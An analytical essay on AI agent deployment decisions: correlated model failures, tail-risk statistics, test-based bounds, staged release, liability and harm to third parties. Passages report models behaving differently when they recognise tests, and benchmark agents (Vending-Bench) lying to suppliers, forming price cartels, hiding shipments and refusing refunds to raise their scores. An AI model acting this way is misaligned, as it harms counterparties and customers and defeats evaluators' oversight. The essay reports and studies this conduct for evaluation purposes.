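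Some pairs of models share fewer failures than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured the similarity of text from 38 models by how well a compression program could exploit patterns the texts shared. They then measured how often pairs of models gave the same wrong answers on ten benchmarks, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. The average was 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar text and 0.086 for the least similar. A deployer could use text similarity to choose a second model, but even the least similar pairs agreed on wrong answers more often than chance.

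Shared errors limit what a deployer can gain by consulting several models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among people. Averaging the three models' forecasts is equivalent to averaging about 1.2 independent forecasts, while averaging three people's forecasts is equivalent to averaging about 1.9 to 2.5. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that were wrong tended to choose the same wrong option and could outvote those that were right.

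Voting worked better in Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They asked coding agents to write a missile-interception program from one specification, then ran 48 of the resulting programs on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Most of the faulty programs contained the same geometrical error. They used the circle through three points where the specification called for the smallest circle containing them.

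Taking a majority vote among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131. One program failed 10,469 times and accounted for more than half of the original average, but two better programs could outvote it. No group of three failed more than 419 times. The median number of failures was zero for both single programs and groups of three, so a deployer who looked only at the median would see no benefit from voting.

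### Rare harms in constant use

Suppose D also causes a $1 million loss once in 100,000 tasks. Its success rate falls by no more than 0.001 percentage points, and its median for one task is still +$10. But at 1,000 tasks a day, D handles 365,000 a year. If the losses are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^365,000, or 97%. The median year has three such losses. D's ordinary work earns about $2.83 million a year, so the median year ends with a net loss of about $170,000.

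If the losses came from a fault that affected all of a day's tasks at once, the chance of any loss in a year would be only about 0.4%. The average number of losses would be the same, but a bad day would cost $1 billion. The median annual profit would be $2.83 million.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) warn in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a model can behave safely in a small trial and then cause harm when it handles billions of requests. They estimate how likely each test query is to produce a harmful response, and measure how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries. They use that growth to forecast the risk of harm across up to a thousand times as many queries.

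A deployer can divide a yearly risk limit by the number of tasks in the year to get a limit per task. If the firm accepts a 5% chance of a $1 million loss in a year, D's chance of causing one can be at most 1 in 7.3 million per task. This limit is safe even if failures coincide, because the chance that at least one task causes the loss can't exceed the sum of the chances for each task. Shabadi and Alur (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions*, use the same principle to divide a risk limit among agents that work in sequence. They decide on the chain as a whole and define its loss as the largest loss that any agent in it causes. They prove that their method's choice of agents is close to the best possible when the agents' losses are independent.

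### Samuelson's fallacy of large numbers

A cautious deployer might refuse to run A once but agree to run it 1,000 times. Samuelson argued in *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963) that this combination can be inconsistent. He had offered colleagues a coin toss in which they would either win $200 or lose $100. One refused because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but said he would accept 100 such tosses. According to Stefánsson's *Is risk aversion irrational?*, the 100 tosses have an expected gain of $5,000 and only a one-in-2,300 chance of losing money.

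Samuelson's theorem applies to someone who maximizes expected utility and would refuse a single toss at every level of wealth the series could lead to. After 99 tosses, they would refuse the hundredth whatever the earlier results, so they should prefer a series of 99 to a series of 100. By the same reasoning, they should prefer 98 to 99, and so on down to no tosses.

The exponential utility curve from the case for expected value meets this condition, because it assigns a given bet the same value at every level of wealth. With a risk tolerance of $100, one run of A is worth −$64 to the deployer, so 1,000 independent runs are worth about −$64,000. The deployer would pay that much to avoid an almost certain profit of around $230,000, because the curve gives enormous weight to the remote chance that nearly every task fails.

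Stefánsson cites the economist Matthew Rabin, who calls Samuelson's conclusion "crazy" and blames expected utility theory. Other critics instead conclude that refusing the single toss is irrational.

A third group points out that the condition about wealth often doesn't hold. Samuelson himself added in a footnote that a long series might be worth accepting if the person would take single tosses when richer and if losses did not become infinitely painful as the person got poorer. Ross (1999), in *Adding Risks*, argued that accepting a long series of good bets is both consistent with expected utility and "quite usual". Hammarlid (2002), in *When to Accept a Sequence of Gambles*, found that a person eventually accepts a series if more money always has some value and the disutility of losses is limited in a certain way. But Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing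 Absolute Risk Aversion*, found that people who become more willing to take a given bet as they get richer need more wealth to accept a longer series, so someone too poor to accept one toss would also refuse a hundred.

Stefánsson questions the step from 99 tosses to 100. It relies on a principle called event-wise dominance, which says that if you would prefer one option whichever of several events occurred, you should prefer it before you know which will occur. Here the events are the possible results of the first 99 tosses. None of them determines the hundredth toss, and whenever that toss wins, the longer series is better. Stefánsson argues that people who find the common choices in Allais's lotteries reasonable already have grounds to reject this principle. Without it, they can refuse one toss and accept a hundred. But their decision then depends on whether they consider a bet alone or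 as one of all the bets they will ever face, so they have to justify considering it one way rather than the other.

Samuelson thought his colleague had confused adding risks with dividing them. An insurer that doubles the number of ships it covers also doubles its largest possible loss. Each owner's risk falls if more owners share the same ships. The colleague should have asked for 100 tosses that each win $2 or lose $1. Similarly, 100 runs of A at a hundredth of the stakes have the same expected value as one full run, $230, but a standard deviation of about $50 instead of $504.

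It also helps to calculate the distribution of the total instead of relying on intuition. In *Investment Decisions and Time Horizon*, business students judged gambles they would play once, five or 50 times. They knew that the standard deviation of the total grows with repetition, but they made systematic mistakes about the distribution and still showed signs of Samuelson's fallacy.

### When repetition settles the disagreement

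Over enough tasks, the four rules agree on whether the total is good, provided that gains and losses add up, tasks are independent and the firm can afford the losses along the way. The expected total grows faster than its standard deviation, so the median and the worst-5% average end up with the same sign as the mean, and the chance of a profit approaches 100% if the mean is positive or 0% if it is negative. A's worst-5% average becomes positive at 17 tasks, but an agent with a narrow margin needs many more. If B's failure rate fell to 0.94%, it would earn an average of $1 per task, but its worst-5% average would stay negative until about 160,000 tasks.

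A firm with small reserves may not survive that long. If it has to stop using A once it has lost $500, it has an 18% chance of eventually having to stop. With reserves of $2,000, the chance is about 0.1%. Repetition also doesn't protect against a fault that makes every task fail at once. A budget that compounds needs the separate calculation given in the case for the median.

The disagreement also remains for a job that a company does only once, such as moving its customer records. A company with many unrelated projects of similar size can treat them as a series and accept A for each one. This reasoning doesn't apply to a company with only a few projects, or with one large enough to bankrupt it.

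## What tests can establish about each rule

The calculations for agents A to D use exact probabilities, but a real deployer has only test results. Five tests can be enough to show that an agent's median outcome is positive. To show that its expected value is positive, the deployer must also know the largest loss the agent could cause, however many tests they run.

### Success rates and clean records

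Suppose an agent passes *n* independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is *q*, the chance of such a record is (1 − *q*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *q* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *q*)^*n* = 0.05, so *q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

Twenty successes in 20 tests are therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to 14%, and 300 successes in 300 tests with a rate of up to about 1%. When all *n* tests succeed and *n* is more than about 30, 3/*n* is a good approximation of this upper limit.

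Agent B fails 2% of the time, so it has a 13% chance of passing 100 tests in a row. A tester needs 149 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. To show with 95% confidence that an agent with B's gains and losses at least breaks even, the tester needs 302 successes in a row. One failure in 300 tests raises the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate from 1.0% to 1.6%.

These bounds apply to one agent that the deployer chose before testing. If a company runs 100 tests on each of 20 agents that all fail as often as B, there is a 94% chance that at least one has a clean record. A simple correction is to divide the permitted 5% error by the number of candidates. With 20 candidates, a clean record over 300 tests then bounds the failure rate at 2% instead of 1%.

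The tests also have to be independent. Running 60 tasks five times each gives 300 results, but if half of the variation in results is between tasks, they provide only about as much information as 100 independent tests. In their READY framework, Chatrath and colleagues therefore group repeated runs of the same task, as well as related cases from the same patient or customer.

For records that include failures, they use the Clopper–Pearson bound, which extends the calculation above. They apply it only to answers the system accepts without review, because they assumed the reviewers' success rate instead of measuring it. They also calculate the lowest reviewer success rate at which the system would still qualify, which gives a hospital a specific figure to check.

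### The median from a few runs

A run has at most an even chance of falling below the median and at most an even chance of falling above it. The range of *n* independent runs misses the median only if every run falls on the same side, which has a probability of at most 2 × (½)^*n*. The range therefore has at least a 75% chance of covering the median with three runs and at least a 94% chance with five, the usual numbers of runs in the business simulations. With 100 runs, the interval from the 40th to the 61st lowest result covers the median at least 96% of the time.

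A test of the median works for any distribution, however large the possible losses. Five profits in five runs show with 95% confidence that the median isn't negative, because an agent with a negative median would profit in all five at most about 3% of the time. B passes this test 90% of the time, even though it loses money on average.

The median takes many more tests to establish when an agent succeeds about half the time. Agent C succeeds on 55% of tasks, and a deployer needs roughly 600 tests to have an 80% chance of showing that this rate is above 50%. If the deployer already knows that C gains $60 when it succeeds and loses $40 when it fails, about 70 tests give the same chance of showing that its expected value is positive, because C breaks even at a 40% success rate.

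### Why the mean needs a limit on losses

If a set of tests doesn't include B's rare loss, the average profit is exactly $20 and the standard deviation is zero. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval then gives a range from $20 to $20, although B's true expected value is −$20.40. Running somewhat more tests can make a misleading result more likely. With 100 tests, one failure makes the average negative, so B has a 13% chance of showing a profit. With 150, B still shows a profit after one failure, and the chance rises to 20%. With 300, it falls to 6%.

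The problem is worse when nobody knows how large the losses can be. The statisticians Raghu Raj Bahadur and Leonard Savage proved in 1956 that no useful confidence interval for the mean can exist in that case. This means no method can turn 1,000 test results into a useful lower bound on expected value that is correct at least 95% of the time for every agent.

If a good agent is altered to have a one-in-100,000 chance per task of a huge loss, a thousand tests will miss that loss 99% of the time. The altered agent's results will therefore usually look the same as the good agent's, but the loss can be large enough to make its expected value −$1 million, −$1 billion or any lower figure. A method that calculates a lower bound on expected value from test results must usually give a bound at least that low to be correct for the altered agent. It must then usually give the good agent an equally low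 bound, because their results look the same. Since the loss could be any size, the only bound that always works is minus infinity.

A cap on losses solves this problem. If an agent gains *G* in each of *n* tests and can never lose more than *L*, then with 95% confidence its expected value is at least *G*(1 − *q*) − *Lq*, where *q* is the upper bound on its failure rate. For an agent that gains $20 in each of 300 tests, this lower bound is −$0.07 if losses are capped at $2,000. With the same test results and a cap of $1 million, it is about −$9,900.

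Tests can't establish the cap on losses, because the largest loss in a test may not be the largest possible. The cap has to come from something like a block in the payment system or a limit on the company's liability. An expected-value rule therefore depends on the same outside controls as a strict worst-case rule.

### How thin the tail is

In a test of 300 cases, the worst-5% average depends on only 15 results. B's true worst-5% average is −$788, but in about 96% of such tests the estimate falls between −$249, when B fails twice, and −$1,461, when it fails 11 times.

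Rarer losses may not appear in a test. A version of D that loses $1 million once in 100,000 tasks has a worst-5% average of about −$205. There is a 99.7% chance that a test of 300 cases will not include this loss, and the measured average will then be about −$5.

The next table shows how many tests in a row an agent must pass, gaining $20 each time, before a deployer can conclude with 95% confidence that the agent meets each pass mark.

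| Pass mark | Losses capped at $2,000 | Losses capped at $1 million | No cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median above 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Success rate of at least 90% | 29 | 29 | 29 |
| Expected value above 0 | 302 | about 150,000 | impossible |
| Worst-5% average loss of at most $50 | 1,728 | about 856,000 | impossible |

Expected value and bounded downside need the most evidence because they depend on the size of losses. Choosing the median outcome or success rate because it is easier to verify would not make a rare loss less likely.

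When a test contains too few severe cases to bound the tail average with reasonable precision, Chatrath and colleagues sensibly advise evaluators to report "insufficient evidence" instead of relaxing the limit.

But their own method for calculating the bound can't account for failures that didn't occur in testing. It uses the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the observed cases and recalculates the tail average each time. If B passes 100 tests without a failure, none of the new samples contains a failure either, so the method gives an upper bound of zero on B's losses. Counting the cases in the tail doesn't reveal the problem, since the worst 5% still contains five cases. An evaluator should return "insufficient evidence" here too, unless they can use a cap on losses to calculate a bound that allows for unseen failures.

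### Bounds from ranked losses

*Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) develops such a bound for AI systems. The method ranks the losses from *n* test cases. The share of future cases with a loss no larger than the *i*-th smallest test loss varies from one test to another, but statisticians know how much it can vary, whatever the distribution of losses. The method uses this to calculate a minimum share for each observed loss, with a 95% probability that all the minimums hold at once.

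They then construct the worst distribution that fits these minimums. They assign any remaining probability to the largest possible loss, so the method needs a cap on losses. The mean, quantiles and tail average of this worst distribution are upper bounds on the real ones. The same calculation covers all these measures, so an auditor can ask for a different one after seeing the results without invalidating the bounds.

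In one experiment, Snell and colleagues used software that lists the objects in a photograph. The software lists an object only if its confidence meets a threshold, and each photograph gets a loss between 0 and 1. They used 500 photographs to choose among 500 thresholds and calculate the bounds, then measured the losses on 1,500 other photographs. They repeated this 1,000 times. The table shows the tightest bound they obtained for each measure with any method, including existing ones.

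| Measure | Average 95% bound | Average loss on other photographs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.055 | 0.048 | 1.1 |
| 90% quantile | 0.166 | 0.132 | 1.3 |
| Worst-10% average | 0.419 | 0.207 | 2.0 |

The bound on the mean loss is close to the actual mean, but the bound on the average of the worst 10% of losses is twice the actual value. A company that required a worst-10% average of at most 0.3 would have to reject software that meets the requirement.

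The choice of method also matters much more for the tail. A simpler method allows the same margin of error at every quantile. With 500 photographs and 500 thresholds, this margin is 9.6 percentage points, so the method has to treat nearly all of the worst 10% as the largest possible loss. Its bound on the tail average was 0.971 out of a maximum of 1. The method that gave 0.419 leaves out small losses that don't affect the result, which concentrates its statistical power on the tail.

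All these methods give conservative bounds. In the trials for which Snell and colleagues list violations, the actual loss exceeded its bound at most 0.5% of the time, although the methods allow 5%. The bounds must hold for every possible distribution of losses, and most real distributions are easier to bound than the worst one.

In *Prompt Risk Control*, Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2023) used the method to choose a language model's system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation. They tested 20 prompts on 3,500 user queries and scored each response for helpfulness and toxicity. A prompt passed if they could be 95% confident that at least 92.5% of its responses had a toxicity score of 0.05 or less. They then chose the most helpful prompt that passed.

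The most helpful prompt overall exceeded the toxicity limit on new queries, while the chosen prompt met it. But the limit is on a quantile, so it doesn't restrict how toxic the most toxic 7.5% of responses can be. A deployer who cares about those responses could use the same method to bound their average toxicity.

*Quantile Risk Control* assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the cases the system will meet in use. Zollo and colleagues checked what happens when this is false by calculating a bound on median toxicity from ordinary queries, then applying it to queries that people had written to provoke harmful responses. The actual median was 0.00083, which exceeded the bound of 0.00078.

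They also developed a correction for such changes. It estimates how much more common each kind of query is in the new setting, selects test cases in proportion and allows for error in the estimates. The actual median was below the corrected bound of 0.01541, but the bound was almost 19 times as high as the median. The correction assumes that a given query is equally likely to produce a toxic response in both settings. *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (2026) removes the need to choose a confidence level and proves that its bounds converge to the best possible ones, but it still assumes that test cases and real cases come from the same distribution.

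### Forecasting failures that tests have not shown

Another approach is to extrapolate from a pattern in near-failures. When a model refuses a harmful request in a test, it may still have a small chance of complying if someone repeats the request. Jones and colleagues call this chance the request's elicitation probability and base their forecasts on it. One request can then count as more dangerous than another even if both produced harmless responses.

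Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability *p* to a score, *s* = −ln(−ln *p*), which increases with *p*. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, suggests that for the highest scores

ln(share of queries with a score above *s*) ≈ *as* + *b*.

They estimate *a* and *b* from the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the most dangerous query among 100,000, they find the score that the line predicts for one query in 100,000, then convert it back to a probability.

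The researchers generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemicals and biological substances, and tested the forecasts on Anthropic models from 2024. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the correct value, compared with 72% across all the test sizes they tried. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores instead of only the highest was too low 72% of the time.

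A forecast within a factor of ten is impressive for an event that never occurred in the test, but an error of that size can still change a release decision. D earns $7.75 per task before any rare losses. Suppose the forecast gives it a one-in-200,000 chance per task of losing $1 million. The expected loss is $5 per task, so D should pass. If the true chance is ten times as high, the expected loss is $50 per task and D should fail.

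The line also depends on only ten queries, so a different test set can give a noticeably different forecast. In most of the misuse experiments, Jones and colleagues measured the chance of one particular harmful sentence, because this takes much less computation than sampling many responses and checking them all. This measurement would miss other wordings of the same instructions. In a smaller experiment with sampled responses, the forecasts remained accurate.

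*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces the work these estimates take by measuring the risk of each query more efficiently. It then calculates the chance that at least one of *n* new queries exceeds a danger level *τ*, which is 1 − P(risk ≤ *τ*)^*n* if the queries are independent. The test used 30% of 7,725 queries to forecast the risk for the other 70%. It therefore extrapolated to just over twice as many queries, much less than the hundredfold increase from 900 to 90,000.

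### Errors that larger tests do not fix

Jones and colleagues also assume in their forecasts that test queries resemble real ones, and they warn that attackers may adapt to a model and that users may find new purposes for it. Chatrath and colleagues similarly limit their conclusions to the kinds of cases and the exact version of the system they tested. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* gives examples of systems that did well in internal assessments and then failed in use. OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the required confirmation, and a New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice.

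When test cases are unlike real ones, a larger test gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Suppose an agent fails on 0.5% of routine refunds and 10% of disputed ones. As a test with only routine refunds grows, its estimate will settle near 0.5%, but if a fifth of real refunds are disputed, the agent's failure rate in use is 2.4%.

Wrong grading has the same effect. If a grader notices only 40% of B's failures, B appears to fail on 0.8% of tasks, which is below its break-even failure rate of 0.99%. B would then almost certainly appear profitable in a large enough test. The solution is to have experts regrade a random sample of the runs that passed and add the failures they find to the estimate. Regrading the runs with the same faulty method would not correct the estimate.

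A model may also behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. Suppose an agent breaks a rule on 2% of real tasks but never breaks it when it recognizes a test, which it does nine times out of ten. Its failure rate in tests is then 0.2%. The 149 tests that would have a 95% chance of showing a failure at the 2% rate have only a 26% chance at the 0.2% rate. Testers can make the tests more realistic, but they can't tell from the results alone whether they have made them realistic enough.

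These errors can affect all four rules, because each rule summarizes a distribution and the tests measure the wrong one. A statistical bound accounts only for chance variation in the sample. A very tight bound from a very large synthetic test can therefore be misleading, and a deployer might learn more from a few hundred real cases.

### Staged release as a way to buy evidence

One way to get real cases is to release the agent for a small share of the work, then expand or stop depending on the results. Such a trial can be worthwhile even when releasing the agent for all the work at once is not.

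Suppose an agent gains $20 when it succeeds and loses $2,000 when it fails. The deployer thinks its failure rate is equally likely to be 2%, like B's, or 0.5%. The expected value per task is −$20.40 at 2% and +$9.90 at 0.5%, for an average of −$5.25. The deployer has 10,000 tasks to do, and could run the agent on 500 of them and continue only if it fails at most four times. The agent has a 3% chance of passing this trial if its failure rate is 2%, and an 89% chance if it is 0.5%.

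| Policy | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Don't release | $0 |
| Release for all 10,000 tasks | −$52,500 |
| Try 500 tasks, then continue if there are at most four failures | about +$36,600 |

The trial loses $2,625 on average, but the deployer gets back much more than that by avoiding most of the losses from a bad agent and keeping most of the gains from a good one.

The trial also needs a cap on total losses. If the agent works on one task at a time and the deployer stops it at the fifth failure, losses can't exceed $10,000, provided that someone notices each failure promptly and something outside the agent limits each loss to $2,000. The deployer shouldn't run all 500 tasks at once, because a shared fault could cause hundreds of failures before anyone could react. If the damage takes months to appear, as it may with a missed diagnosis, the deployer should wait for those results before expanding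 the agent's use.

The deployer should also decide before the test begins when it will stop. Suppose a manager watches B and plans to expand its use as soon as it completes 100 tasks in a row without a failure. B has only a 13% chance of doing this on its first 100 tasks but a 97% chance of doing it at some point in the first 1,000, so a manager who keeps waiting for a streak will almost certainly approve a bad agent.

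Stopping early because of failures doesn't create this problem. In the trial of 500 tasks, an agent fails the trial at its fifth failed task, so finishing the trial couldn't change the decision. A deployer who wants several chances to approve an agent early can divide the permitted error among them. With five planned checks, each would need 99% confidence instead of 95%. An agent with B's gains and losses would then have to complete 463 tasks without a failure to show that it breaks even, up from 302.

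Evidence from a trial can also become outdated. Jones and colleagues note that using real queries from a small beta test makes forecasts more representative but doesn't account for changes over time. They suggest continuing to track the highest elicitation probability after release and using it to forecast how much longer the deployment can continue at low risk. Chatrath and colleagues also consider monitoring important for deciding when a system needs to qualify again, but they leave its design to others.

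### When waiting is worth more than a trial

A trial limits the number of tasks but not necessarily the damage from one failure. If a single mistake could make every patient's medical records public, a trial of 500 tasks may be too dangerous. The deployer could instead wait and gather evidence from simulations, or from an agent that can only recommend actions.

Suppose an agent would earn a hospital $1 million a year for ten years. There is a 10% chance that it has a flaw that would leak the records in its first year, after which the hospital would withdraw it. The leak would do $50 million of damage. The expected value of releasing the agent now is

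0.9 × $10 million + 0.1 × ($1 million − $50 million) = $4.1 million.

This is positive, so the agent passes the expected-value rule. But suppose a year of study would reveal whether the flaw exists. If the hospital waits and releases the agent only if it is sound, it has a 90% chance of earning $1 million a year for nine years, an expected value of $8.1 million. That is $4 million more than releasing now, before subtracting the cost of the study. Economists call this gain the option value of waiting.

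Waiting is better only if the damage is hard to undo. If the hospital could repair the damage for $5 million, releasing the agent now would be worth $8.6 million, more than waiting. The two choices are worth the same when the repair costs $10 million. If it costs less, the hospital should release the agent, see whether the flaw exists and repair the damage if it does.

Waiting also helps only if the hospital learns something in the meantime. A study that would catch the flaw half the time makes waiting worth about $5.7 million, still more than releasing now. If the hospital waited a year and learned nothing, it would face the same risk with one year less to earn money, and the expected value would fall to $3.2 million. RAND's argument for releasing autonomous vehicles early is strongest in this situation, because keeping them off the roads also slows learning.

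## Who bears the losses and whether gains can offset them

The hospital calculation counted all $50 million of damage from a leak as the hospital's loss. In practice, patients would bear much of that damage and receive little of the $1 million a year. An agent's net value depends on whose gains and losses the deployer counts, so two people applying the same rule to the same agent can reach opposite decisions.

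### A firm that can lose only what it owns

Suppose a firm with $10 million in assets wants to release an agent. With probability 0.99 the agent earns the firm $1 million, and with probability 0.01 it causes $5 billion of harm to other people. A court can make the firm pay for the harm, but only until its assets run out. Its shareholders owe nothing beyond what they invested, an arrangement known as limited liability. The firm's expected value is

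0.99 × $1 million − 0.01 × $10 million = +$0.89 million.

For everyone together, including the victims, it is

0.99 × $1 million − 0.01 × $5,000 million = −$49.01 million.

The difference of $49.9 million is the expected harm that nobody compensates.

| Measure | Firm's own gains and losses | Everyone's gains and losses |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | +$0.89 million | −$49.01 million |
| Success rate | 99% | 99% |
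| Median | +$1 million | +$1 million |
| Worst-5% average | −$1.2 million | −$999.2 million |
| Break-even success rate | 90.9% | 99.98% |

The success rate and the median are the same in both columns. The average of the worst 5% of outcomes is far worse in the second, but a firm that applied a $2 million limit only to its own losses would still release the agent, so the limit would do very little to protect other people.

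The firm also has little reason to make the agent safer. A safeguard that halved the chance of disaster would be worth about $25 million to everyone together but only $55,000 to the firm. The firm would make the same calculation whether the possible harm were $10 million or $500 billion, because it can't pay more than $10 million. A firm with more than $99 million in assets would refuse to release the same agent, since it would have more to lose.

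The second column counts only the firm's profit as a benefit. This may understate the agent's value, because customers usually gain too. Releasing the agent would be worthwhile for everyone combined if the total benefit when nothing goes wrong were more than about $50.5 million.

### Liability, insurance and outside limits

Liability makes the firm pay for harm after it happens. In this example it hardly affects the decision, because it lowers the firm's expected value only from $0.99 million to $0.89 million. It has even less effect when victims can't prove what caused their losses. If only 2% of disasters led to a payment, the rate for missed cancers in the mammography model, liability would cost the firm $2,000 on average.

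The law on AI errors is still developing, and Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki explain that claims rest mainly on national tort and product law. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive extends no-fault liability to software, so a victim doesn't have to prove negligence. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes an authorized company responsible for how a self-driving car drives, although the vehicle's insurer still pays the compensation. Rules like these make claims easier to win, but a firm without enough money still can't pay them in full.

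Compulsory insurance can turn a rare loss to strangers into a certain cost to the firm. If the firm had to buy $5 billion of cover, a premium equal to the expected payout would be $50 million. Even if investors lent it the premium, the firm would lose $49 million if the agent worked and $50 million if it failed, so the agent would fail all four rules on the firm's own accounts.

Whether an insurance requirement changes the firm's decision depends on how much cover the law requires. A policy limited to $50 million would cost $500,000, and the firm would still expect to gain about $400,000 by releasing the agent. It would decide against release only if the law required about $90 million of cover or more.

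An outside limit is a restriction that the firm can't remove, such as a cap on what the agent can access. If such a cap kept the possible harm to $10 million, the firm could pay for all of it.

| Arrangement | Firm's expected value from release | Choice by expected value | Result for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | +$0.99 million | release | −$49.01 million |
| Liability up to the firm's assets | +$0.89 million | release | −$49.01 million |
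| Liability and $50 million of cover | +$0.40 million | release | −$49.01 million |
| Liability and $5 billion of cover | −$49.01 million | don't release | $0 |
| Liability and a cap on harm of $10 million | +$0.89 million | release | +$0.89 million |

Full insurance and the cap both align the firm's interests with everyone's. Insurance stops the release of this agent but would allow a safer one. If the chance of disaster were one in 100,000, full insurance would cost $50,000 and the firm would expect to gain about $950,000. The cap is better for this agent because it keeps the gains, but it is possible only when the agent can do its job without the dangerous access.

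Real insurers charge more than the expected payout. In the contracts that Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki propose, the premium also includes a charge for the capital that the insurer must hold against unusually bad years. A firm that maximizes its expected value after paying such a premium is therefore partly following the bounded-downside rule, with the insurer deciding how much to charge for the risk of extreme losses.

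An insurer can also require safer settings as a condition of cover. In the mammography study, insurance was worth 7–8% of the tail loss to firms that already used the safest threshold. For poorly calibrated firms, the benefit reached 105% in the diagnostic service, because the contract reduced the capital they had to hold and forced them to change their threshold. This works only if the insurer can observe and enforce the setting, which is easier for a classifier's single threshold than for an agent that can take thousands of different actions.

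The AI insurance market may also be too small for disasters on this scale. Munich Re launched the first major AI insurance product in 2018, and Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki cite an industry projection of about $4.7 billion in annual premiums worldwide by 2032. A single $5 billion claim would exceed a year's premiums at that level. Many customers may run the same model with the same settings, so one flaw could produce claims from all of them at once.

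Sometimes it isn't clear which firm should pay. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, warns that failures can arise between the agents of different organizations, beyond the reach of any one organization's controls. It distinguishes three settings: one organization governs every agent, several organizations share a set of rules, or agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. A liability rule works best in the first setting. In the other two, each firm can argue that its agent would have been harmless without the others, so shared rules have to assign responsibility in advance.

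### Profits made at other people's expense

A benchmark, like a firm's accounts, can leave out harm to others. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* scores each model only on its year-end bank balance, so money it gets by deceiving a supplier counts the same as money from selling a drink.

Claude Opus 5 set a record on this benchmark in the summer of 2026, with an average balance of $11,182. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that it fabricated supplier bids along the way. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) lists the figure among the results of models working alone, although the TechRepublic article attributes it to a competitive simulation. Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games in a separate test, the Arena, where models run competing machines at the same location. The cartels therefore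 can't explain the record, although deceiving suppliers may have contributed to it.

Because models often misremember prices, Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from, or if the model's reasoning shows that it invented the number on purpose. By this standard, several newer models lied too.

| Model | Average balance, working alone | Conduct that Andon Labs describes |
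|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it was never charged for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined cartels in every Arena game |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments and refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected collusion about 30 times |

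In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying its supplier $1.35 per soda. It asked to pay $1.00, and the supplier refused. It then told another supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the new supplier matched that price. If the new supplier would otherwise have charged $1.35, the lie moved $35 from that supplier to the agent for every 100 sodas. The agent's score rises by $35, but their combined total doesn't change.

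A cartel can cost customers more than it earns sellers. Suppose a drink costs $1 to supply, 100 people buy it at $2, and a cartel raises the price to $2.50, at which 80 people buy. The sellers' profit rises by $20, from $100 to $120. The remaining buyers pay $40 more in total, and the 20 who stop buying lose about $5 of benefit in total if demand falls steadily with price, so customers lose about $45. A deployer who applied any of the four rules to the sellers' profit alone would count this as an improvement.

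GPT-6 Astra had the best result and never lied, so misconduct wasn't necessary for high profits. But an owner who looks only at money has little reason to prefer Astra to GPT-6 Sol. A simulated year costs $810 in fees with Astra and $104 with Sol, which cuts Astra's lead from about $1,090 to $380, well within the margin of ±$1,074 that Andon Labs gives for Astra's average. An owner could correct the comparison by subtracting the losses of suppliers and customers, or by counting any run that contains a lie as a failure.

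No real supplier lost money in these simulations. They show what a model may do when its instructions reward only the final balance. A real business would also face refund claims, lost suppliers and fines for price-fixing, so it would bear some of the cost of the harm it caused.

### Whether gains to some can pay for losses to others

A deployer who counts everyone's losses still has to decide whether gains to some people can offset losses to others. Suppose an agent gives each of a million users a benefit worth $60 and will, on average, cause one death. If the deployer values a life at $10 million, the expected value of release is $50 million, so under the expected-value rule the deployer should release the agent.

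Consider two versions of this agent. In the first, each user gets the benefit and bears a one-in-a-million chance of dying. In the second, users still get the benefit, but the risk falls instead on a million people who have never used the agent. The totals are identical, so a deployer who applies any of the four rules to totals will get the same answer for both versions. Many people would accept the first and reject the second. A user might reasonably take a tiny risk for $60, but the bystanders get nothing in return and nobody has asked for their consent.

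Economists distinguish between a change whose winners could compensate the losers and one whose winners actually do. The expected value rule requires only that they could. Offsetting losses with gains is much easier to defend when the losers are actually compensated, as they can be for lost money or a damaged car, but nobody can compensate a person who has died. This is the strongest reason to set a limit on some harms instead of putting a price on them. A limit protects people who didn't consent, however profitable the agent becomes.

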